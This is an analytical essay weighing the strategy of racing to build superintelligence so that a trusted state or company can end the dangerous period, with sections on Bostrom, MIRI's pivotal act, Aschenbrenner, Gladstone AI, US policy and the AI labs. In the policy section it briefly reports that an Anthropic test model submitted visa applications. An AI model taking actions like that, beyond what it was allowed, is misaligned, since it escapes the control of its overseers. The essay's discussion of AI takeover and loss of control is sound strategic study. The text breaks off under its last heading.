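# Racing to superintelligence to end the dangerous period of AI: the arguments for and against

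## What the strategy claims and where it came from

Some strategists hold that the safest way through the arrival of very powerful AI is for a trustworthy state or company to build superintelligence before anyone else. They think the winner should then use the power this brings to end the race by stopping others from building dangerous systems.

Most talk of an "AI race" makes a weaker claim than this strategy does. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) quotes Donald Trump's declaration that "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!", which could as easily be about market share as about military power. Mateusz notes in an analysis for the research group Convergence Analysis that, for years, people who spoke of a race with China left it unclear whether they meant economic competition or a contest for control of the world's future. The strategy is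 about control of the future, and the winner is supposed to end the dangerous period of AI.

Several of the strategy's terms assume part of its argument. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches capable humans across most or all cognitive work. Superintelligence is AI far better than the best humans at nearly all cognitive tasks; Rendall and colleagues suggest that it might be as far above people as people are above frogs or fieldmice. The acute risk period is the time during which some actor's AI could cause irreversible catastrophe and nothing reliably prevents it. If things go well, this period gives way to a stable endpoint, a state of the world in which that danger is low and stays low, which a moratorium that lapses after ten years would not achieve.

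An actor has a decisive strategic advantage when its superiority is "sufficient to enable it to achieve complete world domination", in the words of the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who coined the term in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. Advocates of racing tend to use milder words. Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, has written of "robust military superiority", and Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee, argued in *Situational Awareness* (2024) that superintelligence will give a decisive economic and military advantage. Mateusz treats all these phrases as equivalent. That seems a little hasty, because the strategy requires stopping rivals, and a militarily superior country can still be unable to stop a determined rival from building a data centre.

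Loss of control is a situation in which humans can no longer direct, correct or stop an AI system. Earlier arms races had no close parallel to this risk. The state that won the race to the atomic bomb controlled the weapon, but Rendall and colleagues warn that if a state builds superintelligence, the system itself might become dominant.

### The argument in six premises

Advocates rarely set the argument out in full. It needs at least these premises:

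1. Superintelligence is coming, soon enough to plan for. In a 2023 survey, 2,778 AI experts gave even odds that AI would outperform humans at nearly all tasks by 2047, and expected dates for AGI have moved much closer since. Racers and their main opponents mostly agree here, though some economists and philosophers doubt that AI can set off an intelligence explosion, meaning the rapid progress that results when AI systems do the research that improves AI.
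2. The danger lasts for as long as many actors can build such a system. People who put their hopes in deterrence or in verified restraint dispute this, since they think rivals could hold the danger down without any of them winning.
3. The first actor to have superintelligence gains decisive power over the rest. The quarrel is over how much a lead of months or a few years is worth, and whether rivals could steal or copy their way back.
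4. A trusted actor can get there first. This raises the question of who deserves such trust. It also raises the question of whether rivals would race regardless, because a trusted actor that hurries may create the competitor it fears.
5. That actor can keep control of the system. Here the dispute is about whether safety work can keep up when developers are in a hurry.
6. It will use its power to end the danger, and will succeed. Doubts about trust return at this point, along with doubts about whether a victory would be stable.

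Advocates say least about premise 6. Mateusz finds that their recommendations mostly go no further than reaching powerful AI before the rival does, though Amodei's proposal for a coalition of democracies is a partial exception. The 2025 research agenda *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* rejects the strategy. It lists as open questions what a decisive advantage would look like, how intelligent a system would have to be to provide one, and whether anyone could use that advantage without violence, for instance through persuasion or economic weight.

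Even if all six premises hold, they show only that the plan could work. Recommending a race also requires comparing it with the alternatives and accounting for how rivals would respond. Mateusz treats this as a separate thesis, that racing remains the best option for the United States even if it provokes a hostile reaction. The American atomic bomb project and the bombing of Japan, for example, led the Soviet Union to build its own arsenal. Many critics dispute the comparison rather than the premises. In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) grant many of the racers' central assumptions but conclude that racing is in nobody's interest, including the likely winner's.

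Premises 3 and 5 are also in tension. A system strong enough to overpower the armed forces of a great power is strong enough to threaten its owner. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2025) uses this point to argue against racing at all. Defenders of the strategy can make the decisive advantage more plausible by assuming a more powerful system, but then more depends on its developers having got its goals right.

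### From a single world power to the pivotal act

The idea is older than the current rivalry between the United States and China. *What is a Singleton?* (Bostrom, 2005) described a singleton as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level, which can prevent any threat to its own supremacy. A democratic world republic could be a singleton, and so could a dictatorship or a superintelligent machine. Its appeal was that it could solve coordination problems, such as dangerous arms races, that many independent powers might never solve. Bostrom also saw that a breakthrough in AI might produce a singleton, because an agency with a decisive lead could use that lead to keep others from catching up.

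Much of the later worry is in the same seven-page note. A singleton might be "perpetually stable" if surveillance and mind control let it suppress every internal challenge, and "if a singleton goes bad, a whole civilization goes bad". Unlike a failing state today, a bad singleton would have no competitors, could not lose people to emigration and could not learn from better-run neighbours. Bostrom added that creating a singleton by force while opponents still have significant power could itself be harmful and risky. *Superintelligence* later gave the route to single-power rule its standard name, the decisive strategic advantage.

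The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, made a sequence of steps out of this possibility. In the text of a fundraising appeal, MIRI (2017) reasoned backwards from the outcome it wanted:

- Good long-run outcomes need a stable period, in which people can work out what they want without rushing.
- A stable period needs a prior end to the acute risk period.
- Ending the acute risk period needs some technology that reduces the risk, and the likeliest way to get one in time is for early AGI systems to automate a fairly small set of concrete scientific and engineering tasks.
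- Those tasks need a "minimal aligned AGI": a system that reliably pursues what its developers intend and has only the capabilities the job demands.
- Building such a system needs a well-run project with a technological edge, and developers who understand how the system solves problems internally.
- That understanding needs researchers to steer the field early towards designs that people can understand and align.

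Rob Bensinger of MIRI corrected two misreadings of the list in *Two clarifications about "Strategic Background"*. The list described how MIRI thought things would most likely go if they went well, but some readers took it for MIRI's own plan to build AGI. MIRI used "minimal aligned" to mean that developers should over-engineer for safety and also keep capability to the minimum, because every extra capability adds something else to align. Some readers took the phrase to mean "minimally aligned", as though developers could skimp on safety provided the system was weak.

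The 2017 text required the winning project to have tight operational security, trustworthy command, a commitment to the common good and a heavy emphasis on alignment work. Bensinger later explained that trustworthy command meant, among other things, that non-technical managers would not object if the technical leaders had to delete the code or abandon the project. MIRI did not believe that any existing project met all the conditions. It also wanted the project to have a lead (the time by which one developer is ahead of its nearest rival) long enough to spend a substantial part of it on safety. Arguments for racing also depend on one project winning, but it is much less clear that the winner would have time to spare for safety, since a close race leaves no developer with any.

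Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded MIRI, gave the strategy's decisive step its best-known name, "pivotal act." Here the term means a single deliberate action, made possible by advanced AI, that ends the acute risk period. The original definition was wider. LessWrong's entry on the term, which comes from the older reference site Arbital, includes any action that makes a large positive difference a billion years later. One of its examples is using an AI to copy fifty human researchers into computers and run them ten thousand times faster, which would not save the world by itself but would give people effectively unlimited time to work on alignment. Raising the chance of a good outcome from 50% to 51% would be highly desirable but too small a change to count as pivotal under this definition.

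*AGI Ruin* (Yudkowsky, 2022) gave the fullest argument that only such an act would be enough, which is essentially a defence of premise 2. It argued that because AI chips are everywhere and algorithms keep improving, five other actors will be able to destroy the world two years after the leading actor can. Building only a weak, safe system doesn't solve this problem, since a less careful group will soon build a strong one. So while only a few actors have AGI, one of them must do something large enough to stop the rest. Yudkowsky's stock example was to "burn all GPUs", the chips used to train AI. The example was meant to show how much power the act would require, and Yudkowsky said outright that it was not a proposal.

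In the same essay, Yudkowsky also argued that no act is both weak enough to be safe and strong enough to work, because stopping every other AGI project in the world takes a dangerous level of capability. This is the tension between premises 3 and 5 again, and he thought developers were nowhere near resolving it. He believed the act was necessary, but he didn't think anyone was on course to perform it safely.

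### Critch's objection and MIRI's change of course

The AI researcher Andrew Critch objected to the whole approach in *"Pivotal Act" Intentions* (Critch, 2022), two months before *AGI Ruin* appeared. He accepted that AGI could cause human extinction and that, if other projects are allowed to continue, one of them will probably build an unsafe system. But he did not think it followed that the first developer should shut the others down by force. He argued that a company would have other startling capabilities long before it had AGI, and could show them to influential outsiders who had not believed in them. Those outsiders could then help to regulate the technology.

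Critch also thought the plan would do harm years before anyone carried it out. A team that intends to disable its competitors has to recruit people who will accept an adversarial stance towards the rest of the world. It will struggle to cooperate with other institutions, its members will distrust one another, and once it has a powerful tool it will feel pressure to use it before someone takes away the chance. Competitors who learn of the intention have reason to fear for their safety and to race harder. Critch wanted humanity to have some way to destroy hardware in an emergency, such as non-nuclear electromagnetic pulses, but did not want AGI companies to plan it. A follow-up, *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes*, proposed that many people and institutions bring about the change of direction through many separate acts.

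Some readers objected that people believe in pivotal acts because they expect to fail at persuading the United Nations or anyone else, and that "humanity should do X" is not a plan. The objection is fair, but it makes the case for unilateral action depend on a political forecast, and MIRI revised that forecast within a year or so.

In 2023 MIRI changed its strategy to seeking an agreement among the major governments to halt progress towards smarter-than-human AI until human understanding had improved drastically. MIRI (2024) gave two reasons. First, it had become less hopeful that anyone would find a technical solution in time; its leaders had already concluded in 2020 that the research push begun in 2017 had largely failed. Second, after the release of ChatGPT, the public and policymakers had taken the risk of extinction more seriously than MIRI expected. If governments would not agree to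 a halt, MIRI wanted them at least to build an "off switch", the legal and technical means to impose one later. It thought its strategy was very unlikely to succeed, but that every other plan it knew of was even less likely to.

MIRI kept the goal of ending the acute risk period but gave up on using AI to achieve it. *AGI Ruin* had claimed that restraint only buys time unless all progress in both hardware and software stops worldwide. MIRI then made a halt its policy, and MIRI (2025) still held that the world needs to stop the race through international coordination. So the organisation that did most to work out the strategy's logic no longer supports it, though someone more hopeful about alignment or less hopeful about treaties could use the same reasoning to support it.

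### A calculation with invented numbers

Bostrom's distinction between state risks and step risks, from *Superintelligence*, makes it possible to quantify the case for speed. *State vs. step risk*, on the EA Forum, explains that a state risk builds up with the time spent in some situation, as the risk of an asteroid strike does. A step risk comes from making a transition, and generally doesn't depend on how long the transition takes. Under Premise 2, the acute risk period is a state risk, because each year brings some chance that somebody's AI causes a catastrophe. Building superintelligence oneself is a step risk, and racing means accepting a more dangerous step in return for fewer years of exposure.

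In the simplest version, the chance of survival is (1 − yearly risk)^years × (1 − transition risk). The inputs below are invented for illustration.

| | Years before the transition | Yearly risk | Transition risk | Chance of survival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wait | 20 | 1% | 5% | 77.7% |
| Race | 5 | 1% | 15% | 80.8% |

If the risk is 1% a year, taking twenty years gives an 81.8% chance of reaching the transition, and a 5% transition risk lowers the chance of getting through it safely to 77.7%. Racing there in five years gives a 95.1% chance of reaching it, which a 15% transition risk lowers to 80.8%. Racing is therefore safer by about three percentage points, even though it triples the transition risk. It stops being safer once its transition risk exceeds about 18.3%.

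That threshold depends heavily on the yearly risk, which nobody knows how to measure. At 0.1% a year it drops to about 6.4%, and racing at 15% would be reckless. At 3% a year it rises to about 40%. So two people who agree on how dangerous superintelligence is can still disagree about whether to hurry. Yudkowsky expected other actors to destroy the world within a few years of the leader gaining the ability to do so. In *AGI Ruin*, he wrote that he would accept a pivotal AGI with a less than 50% chance of killing more than a billion people.

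According to the reading-group summary *Superintelligence 27*, Bostrom judged the risks of waiting to be low compared with the risk of the AI transition, so he thought faster progress in computer hardware was probably bad from an impersonal standpoint. The conclusion changes if only people alive today count, because most of them will die within a century unless advanced technology saves them. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* reaches the related conclusion that selfish actors who value their own survival should take greater risks than would be rational for humanity.

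The table also gives both rows the same yearly risk, which favors racing. If the race raised the risk from 1% to about 1.8% a year, through war scares or careless rivals, racing would lose its advantage. The calculation also depends on the trusted actor winning and on no danger remaining afterward.

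## The case for a national project led by the United States

Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness* (June 2024) is the fullest argument for making the United States government the trusted actor. He wants the United States to lock down its AI laboratories, build a lead of about two years over China, and spend part of that lead on safety during the intelligence explosion. It would offer its rivals a deal once they can see they have lost. It would then enforce a nonproliferation regime, with rules and inspections to keep others from building dangerous AI.

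### Locking down the laboratories

Aschenbrenner puts security first because he thinks the American lead is mostly in ideas. He doubts that a shortage of computing power will keep China out. Chinese factories could already make chips of the same generation as Nvidia's A100, which he considered good enough. In ten years, China had also built roughly as much new electricity capacity as the United States has in total. He expected better algorithms to keep American companies ahead, and thought they might soon be worth as much as a computing cluster ten or even a hundred times larger, but an insider could pass on the essentials of an algorithmic advance in an hour-long call.

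Theft of a finished model would be worse. A model's weights are the numbers that training produces, and anyone who copies them has the model. If China copied the weights of a system that can do AI research, it could start its own intelligence explosion, and it might move through it faster than the United States by taking fewer precautions. Aschenbrenner therefore argues that poor security also defeats safety work, because an American company that delays a training run to check its system achieves little if a less careful government is already running a copy.

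He expected the laboratories to leak the key breakthroughs within 12 to 24 months, and doubted that any private company could withstand the full effort of Chinese intelligence. Adequate protection would require vetting researchers extremely thoroughly, monitoring them constantly, having them work in rooms built for classified material, and physically defending the data centres. In *The Project*, the next chapter of *Situational Awareness*, he argued that security alone was almost enough to make a government project necessary.

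### Two years of lead against two months

Aschenbrenner expects developers to need more time in the middle of the intelligence explosion. A project might have to delay by six months to make sure its systems are safe, or turn over much of its computing power to alignment research. After a six-month delay, a project that had been two years ahead would still lead by eighteen months, while one that had been two months ahead would be four months behind.

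Four months would matter because he expects automated researchers to make a decade's progress in a year. At that speed, a two-month gap is worth about twenty months of progress at the ordinary pace. He thinks that could be decisive, so nobody with a two-month lead would dare to stop. Whoever was ahead would also be unsure how long their lead was. He imagines officials debating a three-month delay because their safety measurements have become hard to interpret, and then learning from intelligence reports that China has stolen the weights.

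This is also his best reason for wanting one project. American companies compete with each other as well as with China. A company that is two years ahead of its Chinese rivals but only three months ahead of another American company would fall behind the American one if it delayed for six months. Aschenbrenner says that Western laboratories would have to coordinate to use their lead for such a delay, and he doesn't trust commercial rivals to do so. He doesn't expect regulators to manage it for them, because the situation would change every week.

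The argument shows that a national project could use its lead for safety work, but gives little reason to think that it would. A government that builds superintelligence to beat China will be tempted to keep every month of its lead. The two-year figure is also an illustration, and he doesn't estimate how long the safety work would take. A two-year lead was a demanding target even in 2024, because by his own account a Chinese model had roughly matched GPT-4 a little over a year after OpenAI released it.

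### Why he rejects an early treaty

Aschenbrenner calls the hope for an international safety treaty fanciful. A government that takes superintelligence seriously enough to fear it will also see what it could gain by getting it first, so the United States and China would each have a reason to cheat on any treaty they negotiated.

He worries about "breakout", in which one party suddenly exceeds the agreed limits. Under the arms control of the 1980s, the United States and the Soviet Union each kept thousands of nuclear weapons, so a side that secretly built more would still have faced annihilation. A world with no nuclear weapons would be less stable, because the first country to cheat would have the only bombs. He thinks an AI treaty would be like the disarmed world, because if a lead of months is decisive, one secret crash programme is enough to win.

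That depends on the programme staying secret, which is hard to reconcile with his own forecast that the largest training clusters will cost a trillion dollars and draw 100 gigawatts, about the output of a hundred large nuclear reactors. Inspectors could easily find a cluster that size. A cheater with stolen weights or better algorithms might manage with a much smaller one, though, so the objection weakens his argument without refuting it. He also limits his claim to the early phase around the arrival of superintelligence. For the period after that, he favours arms control on the winner's terms.

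### The deal

The United States would make its offer once it became clear that it would win decisively. Aschenbrenner argues that China and other adversaries would then have no better option than to negotiate, and that the United States would rather negotiate than face a standoff or a last-ditch attack on its project. The United States would guarantee not to interfere in its rivals' affairs and would share the peaceful benefits of superintelligence. In return, those rivals would accept nonproliferation and safety norms.

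The democracies would join earlier, as partners. He wants Britain in the project for Google DeepMind, Japan and South Korea for the chip supply chain, and other democratic allies for their industry. His model is the secret Quebec Agreement, in which Churchill and Roosevelt pooled their work on the atomic bomb and promised not to use it against each other, or against anyone else without mutual consent. The coalition would promise countries outside this group, including non-democracies, not to use superintelligence offensively against them. In return, those countries would give up their own superintelligence projects and accept restrictions on AI with military uses.

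The United States would be responsible for enforcement. It would have to stop Russia, North Korea, Iran and terrorist groups from using superintelligence to develop new weapons, and it would need tools to shut down rogue systems created by other people's careless projects. He cites the nuclear nonproliferation regime as proof that this can work.

The deal would be hard to time. Rivals will sign only once they believe they have lost, but Aschenbrenner also expects a short period in which each side has a strong incentive to disable the other's data centres before it falls irreversibly behind. China would therefore have the most reason to attack just when it becomes sure that it is losing. If the United States makes the offer earlier, China may still hope to win and refuse.

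China also seems to have little reason to believe the promise. Aschenbrenner expects superintelligence to let its owner destroy a rival's nuclear forces, and a government without a deterrent can't punish anyone for breaking a guarantee. Allies with a real veto might restrain Washington, and he says a coalition would provide checks and balances, but he doesn't explain how they would work. He also warns that superintelligence could make a dictatorship permanent, yet his deal would keep the Chinese Communist Party in power and give it some of the benefits.

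He doesn't oversell the result. The deal is supposed to produce "a semblance of stability", which is some way short of a stable endpoint.

### Inevitable, and perhaps also good

Aschenbrenner says he is mainly predicting that a national project will happen. He finds it "insane" to suppose that the government would let a San Francisco startup develop superintelligence. He expects the mood to change as it did during Covid in the spring of 2020, when the mayor of New York was encouraging people to go to Broadway shows only a few weeks before the country shut down and Congress appropriated more than 10% of GDP. He thinks a few more jumps in AI capability and some frightening demonstration, such as a model hacking critical systems, will have the same effect.

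He doesn't think this has to mean nationalisation. The companies might work for the Pentagon as Boeing and Lockheed Martin do, or enter a joint venture with the government more or less "voluntarily". A few hundred core researchers would move to a secure site, and Congress would spend trillions on chips and power.

He also thinks the project is desirable because only a government could keep the weights safe, make the companies coordinate how they use their lead, and negotiate with other states. He trusts the government's chain of command more than a chief executive's. But he presents the project as the least bad option and admits he isn't confident that the government would run it competently.

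The prediction also supports the recommendation, because if a project is coming anyway, it should start early, while officials still have a couple of years to secure the laboratories and learn the subject. This reasoning leaves out the option of not building superintelligence at all. A government strong enough to take charge of the laboratories could also order them to stop, so even if he is right that the state will step in, it may not race.

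Early critics disputed the timetable. Kannegieter (2024), in *AI Timelines and National Security*, argued that the prediction of AGI by 2027 rested on leaps of faith, including the belief that language models can reason. Progress since then has weakened most of that argument. He also worried that leaders who think a struggle for survival will end within three years can justify almost anything, from nationalising laboratories to shutting out foreign researchers, and this concern has held up better.

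### Gladstone AI's plan to buy time

Ten months after Aschenbrenner's essay, Harris and Harris (2025), in *America's Superintelligence Project*, asked how such a project would work in practice. Jeremie and Edouard Harris run Gladstone AI, a company that works on AI and national security. They spent a year interviewing more than 100 specialists, including laboratory researchers, intelligence professionals and former special forces operators, and inspected a working data centre with a team of operators.

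One operator estimated that an attack costing less than $20,000 could destroy a key component of a data centre worth about $2 billion. The site's head of security thought repairs would take at least six months. The supply chain was an equal concern. A single Taiwanese company makes 70% of the world's baseboard management controllers, small chips that monitor servers and keep running when the server is off, and most transformer substations contain Chinese-made parts. Replacing such suppliers would take years.

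Aschenbrenner thought the United States was ahead and would lose its lead through carelessness, but Harris and Harris believe Chinese intelligence has almost certainly penetrated every leading American laboratory. Until someone secures the laboratories, they argue, "there is no lead for us to lose". They think it quite possible that China will watch until an American laboratory is close to superintelligence, then copy what it needs, sabotage the laboratory and let Chinese companies finish the work. If so, an American company that speeds up before fixing its security also speeds up China.

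Outsiders can't check much of this, because most of the witnesses are anonymous and many passages are blacked out. The public cases, such as the Google engineer who passed AI trade secrets to Chinese firms, fall well short of showing that every laboratory is compromised. The claim that security is too weak to stop a determined state is easier to believe, and it is enough for most of the argument.

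The two plans also differ in how they would use AI against rivals. Harris and Harris want "AI-powered denial capabilities" that would let the United States stabilise the world. In military language, denial means preventing an opponent from doing something, but they blacked out their description of these capabilities. Their other proposals suggest what they have in mind. They want the project to be part of a counterintelligence campaign from the start, one that disrupts similar projects abroad, and to use any new capability that gives America more time. Aschenbrenner would have the United States win first and bargain afterwards, whereas this plan looks more like a series of small pivotal acts. It might avoid the single dangerous moment when China learns that it has lost. But it would also mean sabotaging a nuclear power's most valued programme, possibly years before the United States had any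 decisive advantage.

Harris and Harris write that a denial capability is useless if it behaves unpredictably, and that American strategy should give heavy weight to the possibility that superintelligence may be uncontrollable. They still want the United States to move quickly, because China has announced AI investments worth about $275 billion at purchasing power parity. On security, a former intelligence official told them that the only guaranteed defence is to control every component from the mine to the finished building. There is no time for that in a race, so they settle for security good enough to identify an attacker, which would let the United States threaten retaliation.

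### What Washington has asked for and done

The idea reached Congress within months. In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, a congressional advisory panel, recommended that Congress fund a "Manhattan Project-like" programme to race to AGI. The Commission wanted multiyear contracts for AI, cloud and data-centre companies, and top defence priority for their supplies. It described AGI as surpassing the sharpest human minds at every task, which is close to superintelligence. But it only recommended acquiring the technology, and proposed no deal with China and no plan for ending the danger. Congress has not created the programme.

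The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025, *Winning the Race*, aimed to give the United States the world's largest AI industry and have it set the world's AI standards. It proposed lighter regulation, faster permits for data centres, exports of American AI to allies and stricter enforcement of chip controls. It also recommended research on how to understand and control AI systems. It did not propose to build superintelligence, and it treated the American lead as something to keep indefinitely.

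In November 2025 Trump launched the Genesis Mission, with an executive order that compared its urgency to that of the Manhattan Project. The order directed the Department of Energy to combine the national laboratories' supercomputers with federal scientific data, and to train AI models for research in fields such as fusion, biotechnology and materials. The Mission aims to speed up science with AI, not to build superintelligence, and has no plan to stop rivals from building it.

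The name of the "Super Intelligence Force" that Trump announced on October 4, 2026 is weak evidence that it is the project Aschenbrenner predicted. Five days earlier, Trump had signed an order that made "Super Intelligence" the federal government's preferred term for AI in general, as Compton (2026) reported in *Trump signs executive order rebranding AI as 'Super Intelligence'*. The order also gave his science adviser 60 days to draft a legal definition, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *Trump orders US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’*.

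Trump said that the task force would coordinate federal efforts "to ensure that America continues to lead the World in Super Intelligence" (Fortune, *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton*, 2026). Clayton chairs the task force, and its other leaders are the Pentagon's chief technology officer, Emil Michael, and the heads of the Federal Trade Commission and the federal personnel office.

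The task force's early work has been supervision. At their first official meeting, on October 15, the members adopted a charter that gives them 120 days to work out how the government should handle AI. Gold (2026) reports in *White House’s AI task force gets to work* that they also commissioned a report from the president's science advisers on cybersecurity, biosecurity and "model control and accountability". They discussed no new laws or rules. Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*, adds that Michael will build a system for AI companies to warn the government early of breaches, hacks and jailbreaks, and that the first case was an Anthropic test model that had submitted visa applications. A working warning system would partly address Harris and Harris's complaint that Chinese intelligence might know more about OpenAI's advances than the American government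 did.

The task force aims to stay ahead and to catch accidents along the way. Of the four initiatives, only the Commission's recommendation aimed at anything like superintelligence, and none has an endpoint.

### The forecast so far

Aschenbrenner expected the mood in Washington to turn sombre around 2026 or 2027 and a government project to be under way by 2027 or 2028. He predicted an intelligence explosion in 2028 or 2029 and superintelligence in 2030. As of December 2026, up to two years remain for his forecast of a project to come true.

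Parts of this scenario are already recognisable. The director of national intelligence and a senior Pentagon official help to lead federal AI policy. Aschenbrenner had thought that companies might join a national effort "voluntarily", and AI chief executives signed a White House accord in September 2026, but they agreed to police themselves and their companies did not merge. On the day the White House unveiled the accord, the vice president praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies over regulating them, according to Robles (2026), in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*. The leading laboratories remain competitors, and Congress has not appropriated trillions for chips and power. A secret project is conceivable, since even the vice president at the time was not told about the Manhattan Project, but a merger of the world's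 best-known companies would be hard to hide.

Defenders of the forecast can point to the slow start of the atomic bomb project, which Aschenbrenner describes. The government formed a uranium committee in 1939, after Einstein's letter to Roosevelt, but Enrico Fermi waited months for $6,000, and the full effort began only in December 1941. If the Super Intelligence Force is comparable to that committee, the same interval of a little over two years would put the start of a national project at the end of 2028, just inside Aschenbrenner's window. The parallel is loose, because the uranium committee was looking into whether a bomb was possible, while the task force supervises companies that are already building the technology.

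The forecast could also come true in a trivial way. Aschenbrenner predicted "some form of" government project and said that ordinary defence contracting might count, so a few large Pentagon contracts could arguably satisfy it. But his argument needs an authority that can make all the leading developers delay a training run together and can decide who has access to the weights. A task force that relies on current law (Gold, 2026, *The national intelligence chief steering AI*) and a voluntary accord is far from having that power.

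## The case for a safety-minded company at the frontier

Aschenbrenner wanted the government to take charge partly because he didn't trust competing companies to slow down for safety. The founders of several of those companies share many of his fears, but they think a company should lead. They argue that someone will build very powerful AI whatever they do, so a careful developer should be at the frontier. Max Tegmark, an MIT physicist and a critic of this view, says people who work on AI safety have split into two camps, one of which holds it.

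The companies give three reasons for wanting to be at the frontier:

- A leading company can set norms that rivals and regulators copy. This takes commercial success but not first place.
- It has the models that safety researchers need to study. A model close to the best will usually do.
- It helps to decide who holds the power that AI brings. Only here does it matter much who is first.

A company could therefore do most of the research and much of the norm-setting while staying a few months behind the leader. It can justify trying to win only by pointing to the power that winning would give it.

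### Whether someone else would build it anyway

In *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026), Dario Amodei calls stopping AI, or even slowing it substantially, "fundamentally untenable". He thinks the recipe for powerful AI is so simple that if one company doesn't follow it, others will do so nearly as fast. He also thinks authoritarian countries would carry on even if every company in the democracies stopped, and he sees no way to enforce an agreement with them. By September, in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, he was calling for a slower pace, but only as far as the American lead over China allows.

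The AI Now Institute objects in *The AGI Mythology* that talk of inevitability makes the industry's current path harder to contest. That is probably true, and the companies have an obvious interest in such talk, but neither point shows that Amodei is wrong about his competitors.

If others would build the technology nearly as fast, as he assumes, one more careful company does little harm by joining in. But its lead will also be short, so it will have little time for safety work and can't count on deciding who holds the power. His premise therefore supports the arguments about research and norms better than the argument for winning.

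### OpenAI's argument for arriving early

OpenAI wrote in its 2018 charter that it had to be at the cutting edge of AI because policy work and safety advocacy alone would not be enough. Sam Altman, its chief executive, argued in *Planning for AGI and beyond* (February 2023) for releasing a series of increasingly powerful models, so that people and governments could adapt while the stakes were fairly low. He also wrote that OpenAI's best safety work had come from working with its most capable models.

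Altman also made an argument about timing, which appears in the Alignment Forum's copy of the text, *Sam Altman planning for AGI and beyond*. AGI might arrive soon or late, and the "takeoff" from the first AGI to much stronger systems might be slow or fast. Many people at OpenAI thought the safest combination was an early arrival with a slow takeoff, and that an early arrival made a slow takeoff more likely.

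The link is "compute overhang", a stock of computing power that current AI methods can't yet fully use. Suppose researchers discover how to build AGI only in 2045, after two more decades of chip-making. They could run it on an enormous number of chips at once, and it might far surpass human level in weeks. If they made the same discovery in 2030, they would have to wait for factories to make more chips, which would give people time to learn by experiment how to make the systems safe. Altman also thought early arrival would make coordination easier. He didn't explain why, but perhaps fewer organisations would be competing.

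AI companies pay for much of the growth in the stock of chips, but the argument for hurrying to avoid an overhang works only if that stock grows at the same pace whatever they do. In *Our principles* (2026), Altman defended OpenAI's buying huge amounts of computing power while its revenue was still relatively small. Most of these chips will be busy serving customers or training models, but their owners could switch them to a more powerful system very quickly. By buying more chips, a company that hurries may therefore help create an overhang.

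The argument also assumes that hardware is the main limit on how fast takeoff happens. Amodei wrote in September 2026 that AI progress had sped up drastically since about that summer, mainly because AI was helping to build its next generation. An early start evidently doesn't rule out a fast takeoff. OpenAI itself later came to expect AGI through steady improvements rather than one dramatic breakthrough, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI shifts away from sudden AGI breakthrough theory*. If that is right, there is less of a jump to avoid and less reason to hurry.

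One commenter on the Alignment Forum suspected that the timing argument rationalised what Altman wanted to do anyway, and thought that releasing ChatGPT had brought AGI closer while making coordination harder. The blogger Scott Alexander, in *OpenAI's "Planning For AGI And Beyond"*, compared Altman's statement to an imagined one in which ExxonMobil promises to do everything environmentalists want once climate change becomes a real threat. The comparison is a little harsh, but Altman did leave most of the restraint for later. He expected that AGI developers would need to slow down together "at critical junctures", but gave no test for recognising one.

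### The promise to step aside

OpenAI promises in its charter that if a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" comes close to building AGI before it does, it will stop competing with that project and start assisting it. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance that the other project succeeds within two years. If OpenAI kept this promise, the leading project would have one less rival and more time to spend on safety.

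The weakness is that OpenAI decides whether the other project qualifies. A company that entered the field because it didn't trust others with AGI is unlikely to conclude that a competitor is safe enough. OpenAI has kept competing with Anthropic, the obvious candidate, even though Amodei wrote in January 2026 that powerful AI might be only one or two years away.

Altman's 2026 principles don't repeat the promise to step aside, and Euronews (2026) reported that OpenAI had dropped it. That may overstate the change, because the charter on OpenAI's website still contained the promise in June 2026. In the new principles, Altman expects periods when OpenAI will have to work with governments and other AGI developers to solve serious safety problems before going further. This is vaguer, but it might be easier to keep, since no company has to admit that another deserves to win.

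Neither promise would end the acute risk period. If OpenAI joined forces with Anthropic, every other developer could still carry on.

### Anthropic and the race to the top

Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021. In *Core views on AI safety* (2023), Anthropic argued that some dangers may appear only in systems near human level and that some safety methods work only on large models. It admitted a difficult trade-off, since building such models for research may also speed up the arrival of dangerous ones.

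Anthropic tried to limit this effect by keeping most of its work on capabilities unpublished. It also trained the first version of its model Claude in the spring of 2022 and used it for safety research instead of releasing it. It began to release Claude after OpenAI had released ChatGPT and the gap between Claude and the best public models had narrowed. Anthropic's restraint probably delayed the effect by some months, but OpenAI, which was less patient, determined how long the delay lasted.

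*Core views* describes one way to end the danger. In its pessimistic scenario, nobody can control an AI much more capable than people. Anthropic's job would then be to gather evidence of this and warn the world's institutions so that they could prevent anyone from building such systems. This is a real alternative to winning the race, but it relies on a company to announce that its main product should not exist. In *Anthropic - Core Views on AI Safety*, his notes on the essay, Matuschak found no discussion of the enormous incentives that would push Anthropic's founders, funders and employees to accelerate. He also asked why other laboratories would take any notice of its safety work.

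Anthropic's answer to the question about other laboratories is the "race to the top", which Amodei describes as a middle way between leaving AI to authoritarian powers and building it recklessly. A company shows that it can be careful and still succeed commercially, and companies then compete on safety. For example, Anthropic published the "constitution" that describes how it wants Claude to behave, and Amodei hopes other companies will publish good ones too. In September 2026 Anthropic also committed to giving outside evaluators ongoing access much like an employee's.

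Norms of this kind spread most easily when they take little sacrifice or help sell the product, so a rival has much less reason to copy a six-month delay than a document. Amodei seems to accept this, since he asked governments to require the same access at other companies and said that slowing down would take coordination across the industry. Axios' *AI's manifesto war* (2026) reports that in July 2026 more than 1,200 employees of frontier laboratories signed a petition asking Washington to create international tools for deliberately slowing AI. The signers evidently didn't expect competition over safety to be enough.

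At best, the race to the top makes every leading company more careful, including whichever one wins. Its proponents don't claim that it would end the danger.

### Safe Superintelligence's straight shot

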